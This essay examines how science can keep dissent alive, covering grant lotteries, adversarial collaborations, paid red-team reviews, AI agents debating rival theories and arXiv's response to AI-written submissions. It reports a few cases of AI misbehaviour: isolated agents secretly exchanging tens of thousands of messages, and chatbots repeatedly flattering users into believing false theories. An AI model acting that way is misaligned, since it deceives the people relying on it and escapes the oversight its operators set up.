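AI makes grant applications easier to write, but this may not save researchers any time. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a tool that halved the effort of writing every application would leave the total waste unchanged, because researchers would put the effort they saved into writing stronger applications. Similarly, when Australia's national medical funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it.

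The model also assumes that a good idea is easier to write up well than a bad one. If a chatbot removes that difference, the funder will learn less from applications. Researchers with better ideas will still want the grant more, but this matters little if most applicants mainly want it for promotion.

Some applicants now also submit far more applications. In July 2025 NIH said that one researcher had submitted more than 40 in one round, and from September it limited each lead researcher to six a year. It also announced that it would not count applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. The limit affects few people, but a lottery needs one because 40 entries would otherwise give one applicant 40 chances of winning. This is especially true if the lottery accepts entries of 1,500 characters, which a chatbot can write in seconds.

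But a cap hurts unorthodox applicants more than others. If each application has an independent 20% chance, six applications give a 74% chance of at least one grant. If reviewers' dislike of the idea cuts the chance to 5%, six applications give a 26% chance, while 20 would give 64%. Few people could write 20 serious applications a year without AI, so the cap mostly takes away an opportunity that AI had only just created. The originality rule creates a different problem. If an AI system suggests that the gut drug has a second target, a laboratory that wants to test the idea may have to abandon it or hide where it came from, although the mouse experiment would be equally informative whatever the source.

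Funders can use AI to screen large numbers of applications. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tried models trained on its past competitions to flag applications with little chance of winning. People then checked the flagged applications before rejecting them. This saves reviewers time, but such a model would probably repeat any prejudice in the past decisions. It might also reject the same applicant every year, whereas a new human panel could include a sympathetic reader.

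AI could do less harm by checking things that do not depend on whether the idea is right, such as whether the study is large enough to detect the effect it looks for. A person should review any application that fails these checks, and the funder should send a random sample of rejected applications to human reviewers to find out what the AI misses.

*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes another response to the shortage of reviewers. In a 2024 competition, the foundation had applicants review one another's proposals, in addition to the usual panel review. With this method, the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. But applicants who used AI to write their proposals might also use it for their reviews.

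### Access to computing power

A grant that pays for mice and a technician would let the laboratory repeat its experiment, but it might not let the laboratory rerun the simulations behind the receptor explanation or retrain a model without the papers that assume that explanation. Both tasks need specialised chips, and companies own most of them.

Public programmes offer some access to computing power. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation and other agencies launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public supercomputers, along with computing credits and other help donated by companies. In 2025 the UK opened Isambard-AI in Bristol, a public machine with 5,448 advanced chips. It is small compared with what the leading companies use to train their models, so a dissenter could not expect to build a rival to one of the five systems with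 it.

Checking a claim usually takes much less computing than training a leading model. If Isambard-AI ran all year, it would supply about 48 million chip-hours. Reserving 1% for work that challenges accepted results would provide about 480,000, enough for about 95 projects of 5,000 chip-hours each. The 5,000 figure is a guess, and some simulations need far more. Chip-hours are easy to divide, so a programme could give many small allocations by lottery and larger ones to projects whose first results justified them.

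Such a reserve would need its own rules, because programmes that allocate computing time often ask for evidence that the applicant's code runs efficiently on large machines, which favours groups that have used them before. The reserve should also consist of time on public machines, since credits donated by an AI company could put its critics' work on the company's own servers.

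## Do adversarial collaborations and red-team reviews give dissent a real hearing?

With a grant and some computing time, the laboratory could repeat its mouse experiment, but supporters of the receptor explanation could still ignore the result or explain it away. Adversarial collaborations and red-team reviews make that harder. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. In a red-team review, researchers recruit critics to look for mistakes in their work, ideally before publication.

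### How rivals run a study together

The best-known early example of adversarial collaboration is between two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes their dispute about how people judge a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

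Kahneman thought people make this mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller. Hertwig thought some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all bank tellers plus all feminists. He predicted that the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda are "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement".

Mellers and colleagues recommend the following procedure, which includes some lessons from their own mishaps:

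1. The rivals choose an arbiter they both trust, who collects the data and settles disagreements about the study.
2. They design a first experiment together. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would interpret results it didn't expect. The arbiter records the answers.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, they include a replication that both accept.
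4. They assume that the first experiment will not settle the matter, so each side may propose one more after seeing the results.
5. They write one paper together, by an agreed deadline. The arbiter can report the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed in advance.
6. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.

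Different groups of people estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. The average answers depended on whether the researchers also asked about unrelated categories, such as teachers:

| Description | Experiment 1 (one other category) | Experiment 2, proposed by Hertwig (none) | Experiment 3, proposed by Kahneman (five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
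| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig's wording removed the mistake only in the experiment he had proposed. He conceded that ambiguity was just one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance. They still interpreted the results differently, but both interpretations led to new predictions. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the test on 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again with the Linda story, but not with a similar story about a man called James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

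Mellers and colleagues had called their method new. In an *Erratum* (2001), they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used a similar one in 1988 to settle a dispute about setting goals.

In the gut drug dispute, the laboratory and a supporter of the receptor explanation could agree to block the receptor in ordinary mice with a chemical. The supporter would have to say in advance that recovery would count against the receptor explanation, and the laboratory would have to say that continued illness would count against its own view. They would also need to agree on how to check that the chemical had blocked the receptor completely, because otherwise the losing side could blame the chemical for the result.

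Rivals may also have to agree on how large an effect matters. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a recent collaboration with an impartial referee, tested why some students want to cancel speakers. One side set 20% support for restrictions as the level it would consider a problem. It admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but a figure chosen in advance is harder to adjust to fit the result.

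### Testing two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports the collaboration's main experiment, which the Cogitate Consortium ran. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network is probably at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain is essential to this.

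Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing. Researchers who supported neither theory then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who were patients with epilepsy.

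| What the researchers tested | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about a picture | Mainly at the back, and the front adds nothing | At the front too | Both areas showed whether it was a face or an object, but the front rarely showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but the front did not respond as predicted when the picture disappeared |
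| Which areas act together | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory, though a later exploratory one fitted the workspace theory better |

Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge central claims of both theories. They think weak measurements are unlikely to explain why the response predicted by the workspace theory was missing, because they found such responses elsewhere in the brain, and the front of the brain responded strongly when the pictures appeared.

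The supporters of integrated information theory claimed that the results supported their view overall. They blamed their failed prediction partly on having only 12 electrodes in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. This is a reasonable complaint, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that it might explain the result. The supporters also suggested looking for the missing pattern at lower frequencies, but the patterns there lasted less than 0.75 seconds, while the theory predicted that they would last as long as the picture was shown.

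The workspace theory's supporters also published their own interpretation, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside analysis from October 2026. The analysis faults the measurements more than the theories. For example, several other theories also predict that the front of the brain holds the content of what people see, so the test could not distinguish them from the workspace theory.

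In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results but before the paper came out, more than 100 other researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiment had not tested the theory's core claims. An adversarial collaboration can only test claims that the rivals agree to put at risk. Ferrante and colleagues concede that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested what each theory's supporters say about the brain. The supporters can therefore revise those claims and keep the core.

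Adversarial collaboration can also take years. The rivals saw the full results in May 2021 (Cogitate Consortium, *Adversarial testing*, 2025), but *Nature* did not publish them until April 2025. The consortium also designed a second experiment, in which people play a video game while pictures appear in the background. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, with thresholds for the evidence set in advance.

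### Do rivals change their minds?

Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* recounts that Kahneman advised the consortium not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. But he also thought the exercise could be worthwhile because other people might change their minds, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said of people's minds that "they just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, though serious conflicts were rare and many thought the result was better.

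These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and none of those who replied had abandoned a collaboration. People who agree to work with an opponent are probably also more open to persuasion than those who refuse.

A dissenter may find it hard to get a powerful opponent to agree to a collaboration. Even when the opponent agrees, the two are not equals. One participant in the survey felt anxious because the researcher on the other side was about ten times more accomplished. An arbiter can protect the weaker side once the project has started, but cannot force the stronger side to take part.

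Some disputes lack an experiment that could settle them. For these, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes that rivals agree in advance on what would count as progress and publish only if they achieve it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this method to a philosophical dispute. Requiring progress before publication should prevent papers that merely restate both positions. But if the rivals fail, outsiders don't learn why, and a dissenter might want a public record of where the majority stopped giving reasons.

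### Paying critics to find mistakes

Red-team review doesn't need an opponent with a rival theory. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of reforms in science, describes red teams as researchers who play devil's advocate with one another's work. They look for errors throughout a project, preferably early, when fixing a mistake can save a lot of money.

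In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and his colleagues paid a red team of five scientists $200 each to criticise a planned study and its manuscript, plus $100 for each critical problem they found. An arbiter decided which problems were critical, and there were more than a dozen. One paper is too few to show how useful red teams usually are, but this red team cost little compared with a flawed study.

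The ERROR programme, which Malte Elson at the University of Bern and his colleagues launched in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper and up to 2,500 more if they find a serious error. Authors who take part also receive a small fee, which rises if the reviewers find only minor errors or none. The programme started with 250,000 francs and planned to check about 100 papers over four years, an average of about 2,500 francs a paper. In its first published review, the psychologist Russell Poldrack found only minor errors in a paper by Jan Wessel.

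That result is useful to readers of Wessel's paper, but the programme cannot easily estimate how often papers contain serious errors, because its reviewers need the authors' consent and data, and careless authors have more reason to refuse. Paying for errors may also tempt reviewers to exaggerate, so someone independent has to judge how serious each error is.

AI can do some of this checking cheaply. In 2024 a paper on toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils multiplied 60 by 7,000 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made people's exposure seem much closer to the safety limit than it was. Peer reviewers missed the mistake, but an AI model found it when given the paper. False alarms are a problem, though. In 2025 Nick Brown, who looks for errors in research papers, checked 40 papers that an AI service had flagged and found that 14 of the alarms were false. Later models have probably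 improved.

A red team is much less likely to notice a mistake its members share with the authors. A team of pathologists might have checked every number in Eddy Palmer's ulcer study without questioning his stain. Reviewers who recalculated the receptor simulations might never question the assumption of a single target. A funder that wants to test an assumption needs to recruit at least one critic who doubts it.

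### Rival models and separating experiments

AI systems could take over parts of an adversarial collaboration. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which two agents each defend a different theory. Each agent proposes an experiment whose results its theory should predict better than the other agent's theory. King's robot scientist Adam chose experiments for a similar purpose, but without agents arguing for each hypothesis.

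Choosing such an experiment is partly a calculation. Suppose a laboratory gives the gut drug to ordinary mice, and both the receptor explanation and a rival explanation with a second target predict that 90% will recover. The result can't show which is right. Now suppose it uses mice without the receptor. The receptor explanation predicts that 10% will still recover, while the rival predicts 70%. Each mouse that recovers multiplies the odds of the rival against the receptor explanation by seven, and each mouse that stays ill divides them by three. A program can compare thousands of possible experiments this way and choose the one expected to be most informative.

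In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) combined this kind of calculation with AI agents that defended theories. They simulated data from three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. Their system identified the theory that had generated the data, though less reliably in the hardest conditions.

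However, one of the three theories in the simulation was always true. In the Cogitate study, important predictions of both theories failed, so a system that had to name a winner would have hidden the most interesting result. Such a system needs to be able to reject every theory it compares, and somebody still has to propose the right theory.

AI agents defending rival theories have no reputation to protect, so they can freely state what would count against their theories. But an agent's concession doesn't oblige anyone else to change anything. If the agent defending the receptor explanation conceded, the five leading systems would still give doctors the same answer until their developers changed them. For an adversarial collaboration to matter, someone who controls a system has to agree in advance what they will change if one side concedes.

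### Machine science with its own rules

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, November 2026) proposes rules for research communities in which AI agents write and review papers. Journals would choose reviewers run by different people or organisations and, where possible, from different model families. They would record each reviewer's judgement before showing it to the others, and log which model wrote each contribution.

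If five reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 83%. If four of them read the first review and follow it, the chance stays at 30%. Copies of one model could have a similar effect even if they never saw one another's work, because AI reviewers resemble one another.

Keeping agents apart is difficult. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A journal would have to check that its reviewing agents were separate. If it kept a public log of its decisions, as Törnberg recommends, it would need to leave the reviews out of the log until all the reviewers had finished.

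Other parts of the proposal would help dissenters more directly. Journals would judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important, which would make it easier to publish replications and negative results. Authors could appeal to independent judges. Journals would also reward substantive challenges to published claims and link each correction to later work that relied on the corrected claim. Operators would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own, though they might write superficial reviews or trade favours.

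Törnberg has built an experimental journal called MoltJournal that follows several of these rules. He has an interest in its success, but he presents the rules as hypotheses. He proposes giving similar groups of agents the same tasks, including manuscripts with known errors, under different rules to see which groups correct more errors. Experimenters could also test whether the rules help dissent as well as accuracy. They could give one agent a true finding that contradicts what the others believe, then count how often the group accepts it.

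### Does assigned dissent work?

Agents instructed to defend a theory are devil's advocates, so it matters whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two in small group discussions. In some groups one member really disagreed with the others, while in other groups somebody argued the same position after the experimenters had openly asked them to play devil's advocate.

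Sincere dissenters prompted the others to think of more and better solutions, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more reasons for the opinion they already held. Devil's advocates were less effective even when they believed the view they had to defend. Listeners seemed to be influenced by knowing that the objection was a role, and not just by the arguments or the speaker's beliefs.

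These were short discussions among volunteers, and the researchers mostly counted and rated ideas rather than measuring who reached the truth. But in 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern among managers, with sincere disagreement doing more than devil's advocacy to make groups look for information against the choice they preferred. Devil's advocates can still help. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decision-makers who heard one did better than those who received only an expert's recommendation.

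This evidence weakens the case for replacing human dissenters with artificial ones. Even if an AI agent argues as well as the sincere believers Mill wanted students to hear, listeners who know that a company runs it to produce objections may treat those objections as a formality and become more confident in the receptor explanation. Hiding the assignment might make the agent more persuasive, but it would deceive people and make them trust later critics less.

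Whether AI systems give less weight to objections from a devil's advocate is a separate question that researchers could easily test. They could give a system the same objection several hundred times, attributing it sometimes to a sincere critic and sometimes to a devil's advocate, and compare how often the system changed its answer. A system that gave assigned objections less weight would have learned a human habit that makes little sense for it, because an argument is equally good whether or not the person making it believes it.

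A critic's sincerity matters less if the objection leads to an experiment. If an agent told to attack the receptor explanation suggests blocking the receptor with a chemical, the agent's beliefs won't affect whether the mice recover. Assigned critics may therefore be most useful for finding errors and proposing tests. A community still needs people who believe the majority is wrong, since they are more likely to keep pursuing an objection when an assigned critic would move on to its next task.

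### Making the majority answer

All these methods depend on the majority's cooperation. Kahneman and Hertwig wanted to settle their dispute, and the ERROR programme checks work only if its authors agree. The laboratory with the mice may never get that cooperation, yet Longino's condition of uptake requires a real response from the community even if its leaders don't want to give one.

Journals and funders could require an adversarial collaboration or red-team review before publishing a claim or paying for research that relies on it. Answering objections takes time, so not every objection should trigger the requirement. A reasonable trigger would be a new measurement that conflicts with the claim's predictions, provided that the critic has released the data and that reviewers who recorded their judgements separately consider the methods sound. The critic would also have to say what result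 would make them withdraw the objection.

A named person responsible for the claim would then have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to do one of three things:

- revise the claim;
- point to existing evidence that answers the objection;
- agree to a joint experiment with an arbiter.

If nobody answered, the journal would mark the claim as contested and link the objection to the claim and to later papers that relied on it. The arbiter could also run the experiment with the critic alone and report the refusal, as Mellers and colleagues suggest for a rival who stops cooperating. A bad answer would still count, but others could read and criticise it.

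Journals and funders have no such power over the companies that run the five systems, but hospitals and health services have some because they are customers. They could refuse to buy a medical system unless its operator agreed to answer qualifying objections and display any it had not answered. Operators would gain too. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that when AI makes competent-looking judgements easy to produce, people learn more from a claim that has survived adversarial testing than from one that reviewers have merely approved. An operator that had tested the receptor explanation against its critics could use the result to sell its system.

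If the operator refused a test, a doctor who asked its system how the gut drug works would get the receptor explanation. The answer would include a note that mice without the receptor had recovered and that the operator had not explained why.

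## How can useful heterodoxy be told from crankery when AI multiplies submissions?

Requiring the majority to answer serious objections works only if somebody can tell those objections from crankery, the persistent defence of a claim without any real response to the evidence against it. Editors and moderators have long done much of this sorting at a glance, because cranks' papers tended to look wrong before anybody checked their claims.

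### What a glance used to reveal

arXiv is the main server on which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints. Its founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that its moderators practise "career review" more than peer review. They would skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that each author knew the field. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong failed because its author seemed unaware of why the claim was improbable, not because the claim was new.

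A glance at a paper could separate serious work from crankery because serious work was hard to imitate. Writing fluent technical prose and knowing which papers to cite took years of training. Even a bad paper took weeks to write, so few people wrote one without some reason to think they had a result.

A language model removes most of that effort. Ginsparg and his son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, and with no technical content from them, it produced a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. The flaws in such papers appear only when somebody follows the argument. A physicist commenting on the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* kept a folder of them, and by the end of 2025 was adding one a week from a single narrow specialism. The explanations of why the work mattered became more coherent,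 but the logic still failed in the middle, where the authors had to justify the new idea.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They estimated from the wording of abstracts when each author started using a language model, then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who had not started. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences.

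They also scored how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, an AI conference, showed the same reversal. An editor who still favours sophisticated prose would therefore tend to pick the weaker of two AI-assisted papers.

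Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these differences. People may start using a model just when they have a lot to write, and the detection method misses authors who edit heavily. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Reference lists have become less informative too. AI adopters cited slightly newer and less famous work, and were 11.9% more likely to cite books. This is good for the breadth of science, but a moderator can no longer assume that the author found the sources unaided. An invented reference still shows carelessness, though any author can now use software to check that every cited paper exists.

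Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can't rely on the writing will judge papers by the author's reputation and university instead. Those would be bad criteria for finding heterodox work, since Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology and Marshall was a trainee.

### How many papers arrive

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300, which works out at four to nine papers each, every day of the month.

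Other servers and conferences are growing too. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) cites a *Nature* estimate that the most popular servers will post more than 900,000 preprints in 2026, about twice as many as in 2022, though the count includes duplicates. ICLR had 19,490 papers under review for 2026, up from 7,243 submissions two years earlier. Some of that rise comes from growth in AI research itself.

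arXiv has responded with a series of rules, most of which the journalist Gault (2026) describes:

- **October 2025:** authors of review articles and position papers in computer science must show that a journal or conference has already accepted them. The Decoder notes that such papers had never officially qualified, but moderators used to let them in.
- **January 2026:** first-time authors need an endorsement from an established author in their field. An institutional email address used to be enough.
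- **February 2026:** every paper needs an English version. Physics Today reports that about 1% of submissions were in other languages.
- **May 2026:** authors who leave clear evidence that they did not check AI output, such as invented references, face a one-year ban. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement, which adds that their later papers must first pass peer review elsewhere.
- **October 2026:** nobody may submit more than two papers a month.

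Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, according to The Insider, but a paper with several authors counts only against whoever uploads it. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,000 papers in October, the first month of the limit. One month is little evidence of the limit's effect, but Ginsparg said in 2025 that most of the surge came from new submitters, and a limit on prolific authors hardly affects them.

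### Amateurs with a chatbot

Some of the new authors are padding their CVs, but others sincerely believe they have discovered something. Singh mentions a man who spent three weeks certain he had found a new branch of mathematics. He appears to be Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, whose story *The New York Times* told in August 2025. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi, and over 21 days the conversation turned into a theory that would supposedly break internet encryption, so he wrote to warn security agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and each time it reassured him. He gave up the theory after Google's Gemini told him it was almost certainly wrong.

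In July 2025 Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, said on a podcast that talking to chatbots about quantum physics had brought him close to interesting breakthroughs. That month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT had assured a man his theory of faster-than-light travel was sound, and that he later needed hospital treatment. Newer models may flatter users less.

Unlike a typical crank, Brooks repeatedly asked for criticism and changed his mind when he got some. But he mistook a chatbot's agreement for a colleague's judgement, so a moderator learns little from an author's statement that an AI system has checked the work.

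Outsiders using AI are sometimes right, however. *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, from the Polish news site RMF24, reports that people without advanced training have used AI to solve hard mathematical problems. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the University of Arkansas describes one paper that correctly solved a long-standing problem but was badly written. A moderator who judged it by the writing would have rejected it, and might have accepted a well-written paper with no substance.

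### The arithmetic of rare good ideas

Suppose one of 1,000 submissions is valuable, and a screen has a 90% chance of passing it and a 5% chance of passing each of the others. On average, about 51 papers pass, and fewer than 2% of them are valuable. If AI adds 9,000 worthless papers, about 501 pass, and fewer than 0.2% are valuable. The screen is as accurate as before, but readers must go through about ten times as many papers to find the valuable one.

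If they only have time for 51 papers, they need a stricter screen that passes 0.5% of the worthless ones. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, that screen passes only about 64% of valuable papers. The valuable paper's chance of rejection then rises from 10% to about 36%, even though the paper is unchanged.

These numbers are invented, and it is pessimistic to assume that every extra paper is worthless. If AI also multiplied valuable papers tenfold, their share would stay just under 2%, but readers would still have ten times as much to read. Nobody knows the real proportions, partly because it can take decades to learn which papers were valuable.

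Several independent tests help more than one strict test. Passing this screen multiplies the odds that a paper is valuable by 18, because the screen passes 90% of valuable papers and 5% of the rest. If the 10,000 papers had to pass three such screens with unrelated errors, about two would get through, each with a 37% chance of being valuable. Each valuable paper would have a 73% chance of passing all three. But three AI systems that make similar mistakes would not count as three independent screens.

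### Tests that are hard to fake

Lovén argues that AI reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of verifying it. A good test is therefore much easier for someone who is right to pass than for someone who is wrong.

Whether a paper engaged with known objections used to help distinguish useful heterodoxy from crankery, and Ginsparg's arXiv moderators mostly looked for this. A chatbot can now list the standard objections to a theory and write a plausible reply to each. The test still works if a moderator picks an objection and questions the author about it in conversation, but that takes time and favours confident English speakers.

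A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory were wrong. A chatbot that writes such a prediction can't make it come true. But if 10,000 worthless theories each predict something with a 5% chance of happening anyway, about 500 will succeed by luck. Authors therefore need to register every prediction beforehand, and researchers should test a surprising success again before believing the theory.

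Machine-checked proof is the only test here that stays easy to apply as submissions multiply, because a computer does the checking. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But somebody still has to vet each formal statement, and a proof can't settle an empirical claim, such as one about mice.

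Shared data and code let other people rerun an analysis, but they are weaker evidence than they used to be, since AI can invent a dataset that produces the desired result. Raw records, such as breeding logs and instrument files, are harder to invent consistently. But requiring them would be unfair to some medical researchers, who may have promised their patients confidentiality.

Authors can easily promise to retract a claim. Their past behaviour is better evidence, but newcomers have no record. Editors can at least ask every author to name a result that would make them withdraw the claim, and then ignore further papers from anyone who gets that result and maintains the claim anyway.

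### Wegener in 1929

Wegener would have done well if judged on how he handled objections to continental drift. By the last edition of his book, in 1929, he had explained why land bridges could not have sunk, answered his critics at length, and admitted that nobody had yet found the force that moved the continents. Most of his evidence came from published maps and descriptions of rocks and fossils, so other people could check it.

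But his risky prediction that surveyors would be able to measure Greenland's movement had failed by 1933. Nobody knows whether he would have retracted anything, because he died before the result.

A strict checklist would therefore have rejected continental drift, one of the most important ideas in geology, and might have put Wegener in the same category as Duesberg. They differ in which part of the theory failed. The measurements refuted the speed Wegener proposed, but the matching rocks and fossils still needed explaining. The haemophilia study contradicted Duesberg's central claim, that HIV is harmless. A checklist that only recorded failed predictions would miss this difference, which takes some knowledge of the subject to see.

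The tests are more useful for deciding who deserves a reader's time. On this record, continental drift deserved further work in 1933 but not acceptance. Šešelja and Weber reached a similar conclusion.

### Whom each gate would shut out

Servers and journals can't question every author, so they also use gates, which decide whose papers get any attention at all. Every gate shuts out some of the wrong people:

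| Gate | Would wrongly exclude | Would fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Outsiders who know nobody in the field, and insiders whose colleagues reject their view | Groups whose members endorse one another |
| Fee | Authors without grants, especially in poorer countries | Authors whose employers reward every paper |
| Refundable deposit | Authors who can't spare the money or who expect a hostile screener | Authors whom a chatbot has convinced |
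| AI triage | Authors whose style or claims are unusual | Authors who rewrite until the software passes them |
| Random audit | Honest authors who have lost their records | Authors whom the draw misses |

**Endorsement.** According to the science writer Jones (2026), the astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the January rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people". The rule also affects skilled people without connections. In the *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability, asked for an accommodation and were told "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but it shows whom the rule burdens. *Math Endorsement* explains that in mathematics, an author with an institutional email address who has already co-authored a paper on arXiv may get an endorsement automatically.

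**Fees and deposits.** arXiv charges neither a submission fee nor a deposit. A $100 fee would cost every author the same. If the server instead took a $100 deposit and returned it whenever a paper passed the screen described above, a valuable paper would cost its author $10 on average and a worthless one $95. But if screeners rejected half of all valuable heterodox papers, each would cost its author $50 on average. Someone in Brooks's position would expect to get the deposit back, so a deposit would discourage a cautious outsider more than a deluded one.

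**AI triage.** Ginsparg has been building filters that look for signs of machine-written text, including traces of machine translation, and he wants them used only to flag papers for closer human review. If the filters made the final decision, they would probably most disadvantage people writing in a second language. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that the shift in style in 2024 was strongest among authors working in non-native English contexts. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that screening tools soon become outdated because AI tools evolve and users react.

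Random audits exclude nobody in advance and fall mostly on people who submit a lot. If arXiv thoroughly checked a random 1% of papers, about 400 a month, someone who posted 24 a year would have a 21% chance of at least one audit, compared with 1% for someone who posted a single paper. arXiv now finds offenders through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Readers are more likely to complain about a paper whose conclusion they dislike, so random selection would be fairer to dissenters.

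Checking rejected papers at random is a poor way to measure how many valuable ones screeners wrongly reject. In the original example, only about one rejected paper in 9,500 is valuable, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A server could instead mix into the submissions a few disguised papers that later work has shown to be valuable, and count how many its screeners reject.

How strict screening should be also depends on the field. 72news.ru quotes Ginsparg as saying that a crazy theory of cosmology does no lasting damage if it gets out. A bad medical preprint might change what patients take. But the same article describes a comparison of about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions, which found that the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of cases. The comparison covers only preprints that journals went on to accept, so it can't be used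 to judge crank submissions.

RMF24 describes a site called Hexagon, where some mathematicians can now put uncertain cases. It collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still have to verify and understand. A site like this avoids excluding anyone, but its papers may go unread.

The laboratory with the mice might be posting its first paper, and most specialists who could endorse it accept the receptor explanation. It would have a better chance of endorsement if endorsers had to certify only that the researchers understand their methods. The laboratory could also publish its breeding records and say what result would make it withdraw the paper. Someone who submitted a chatbot-written paper about a second target could make the same offers, but would have no mice for an auditor to inspect.

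## How can dissent be protected without protecting manufactured doubt?

Manufactured doubt is disagreement that people produce or amplify to delay action or protect an interest, not to settle a question. It can be harder to recognise than honest incompetence, because its sponsors can hire good scientists and need never publish a false result. An auditor can confirm that a laboratory has mice, but not why somebody paid for them. For example, a company that sells a rival to the gut drug could commission ten honest studies of the receptor and publish only the two that cast doubt on it.

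### Tobacco and climate

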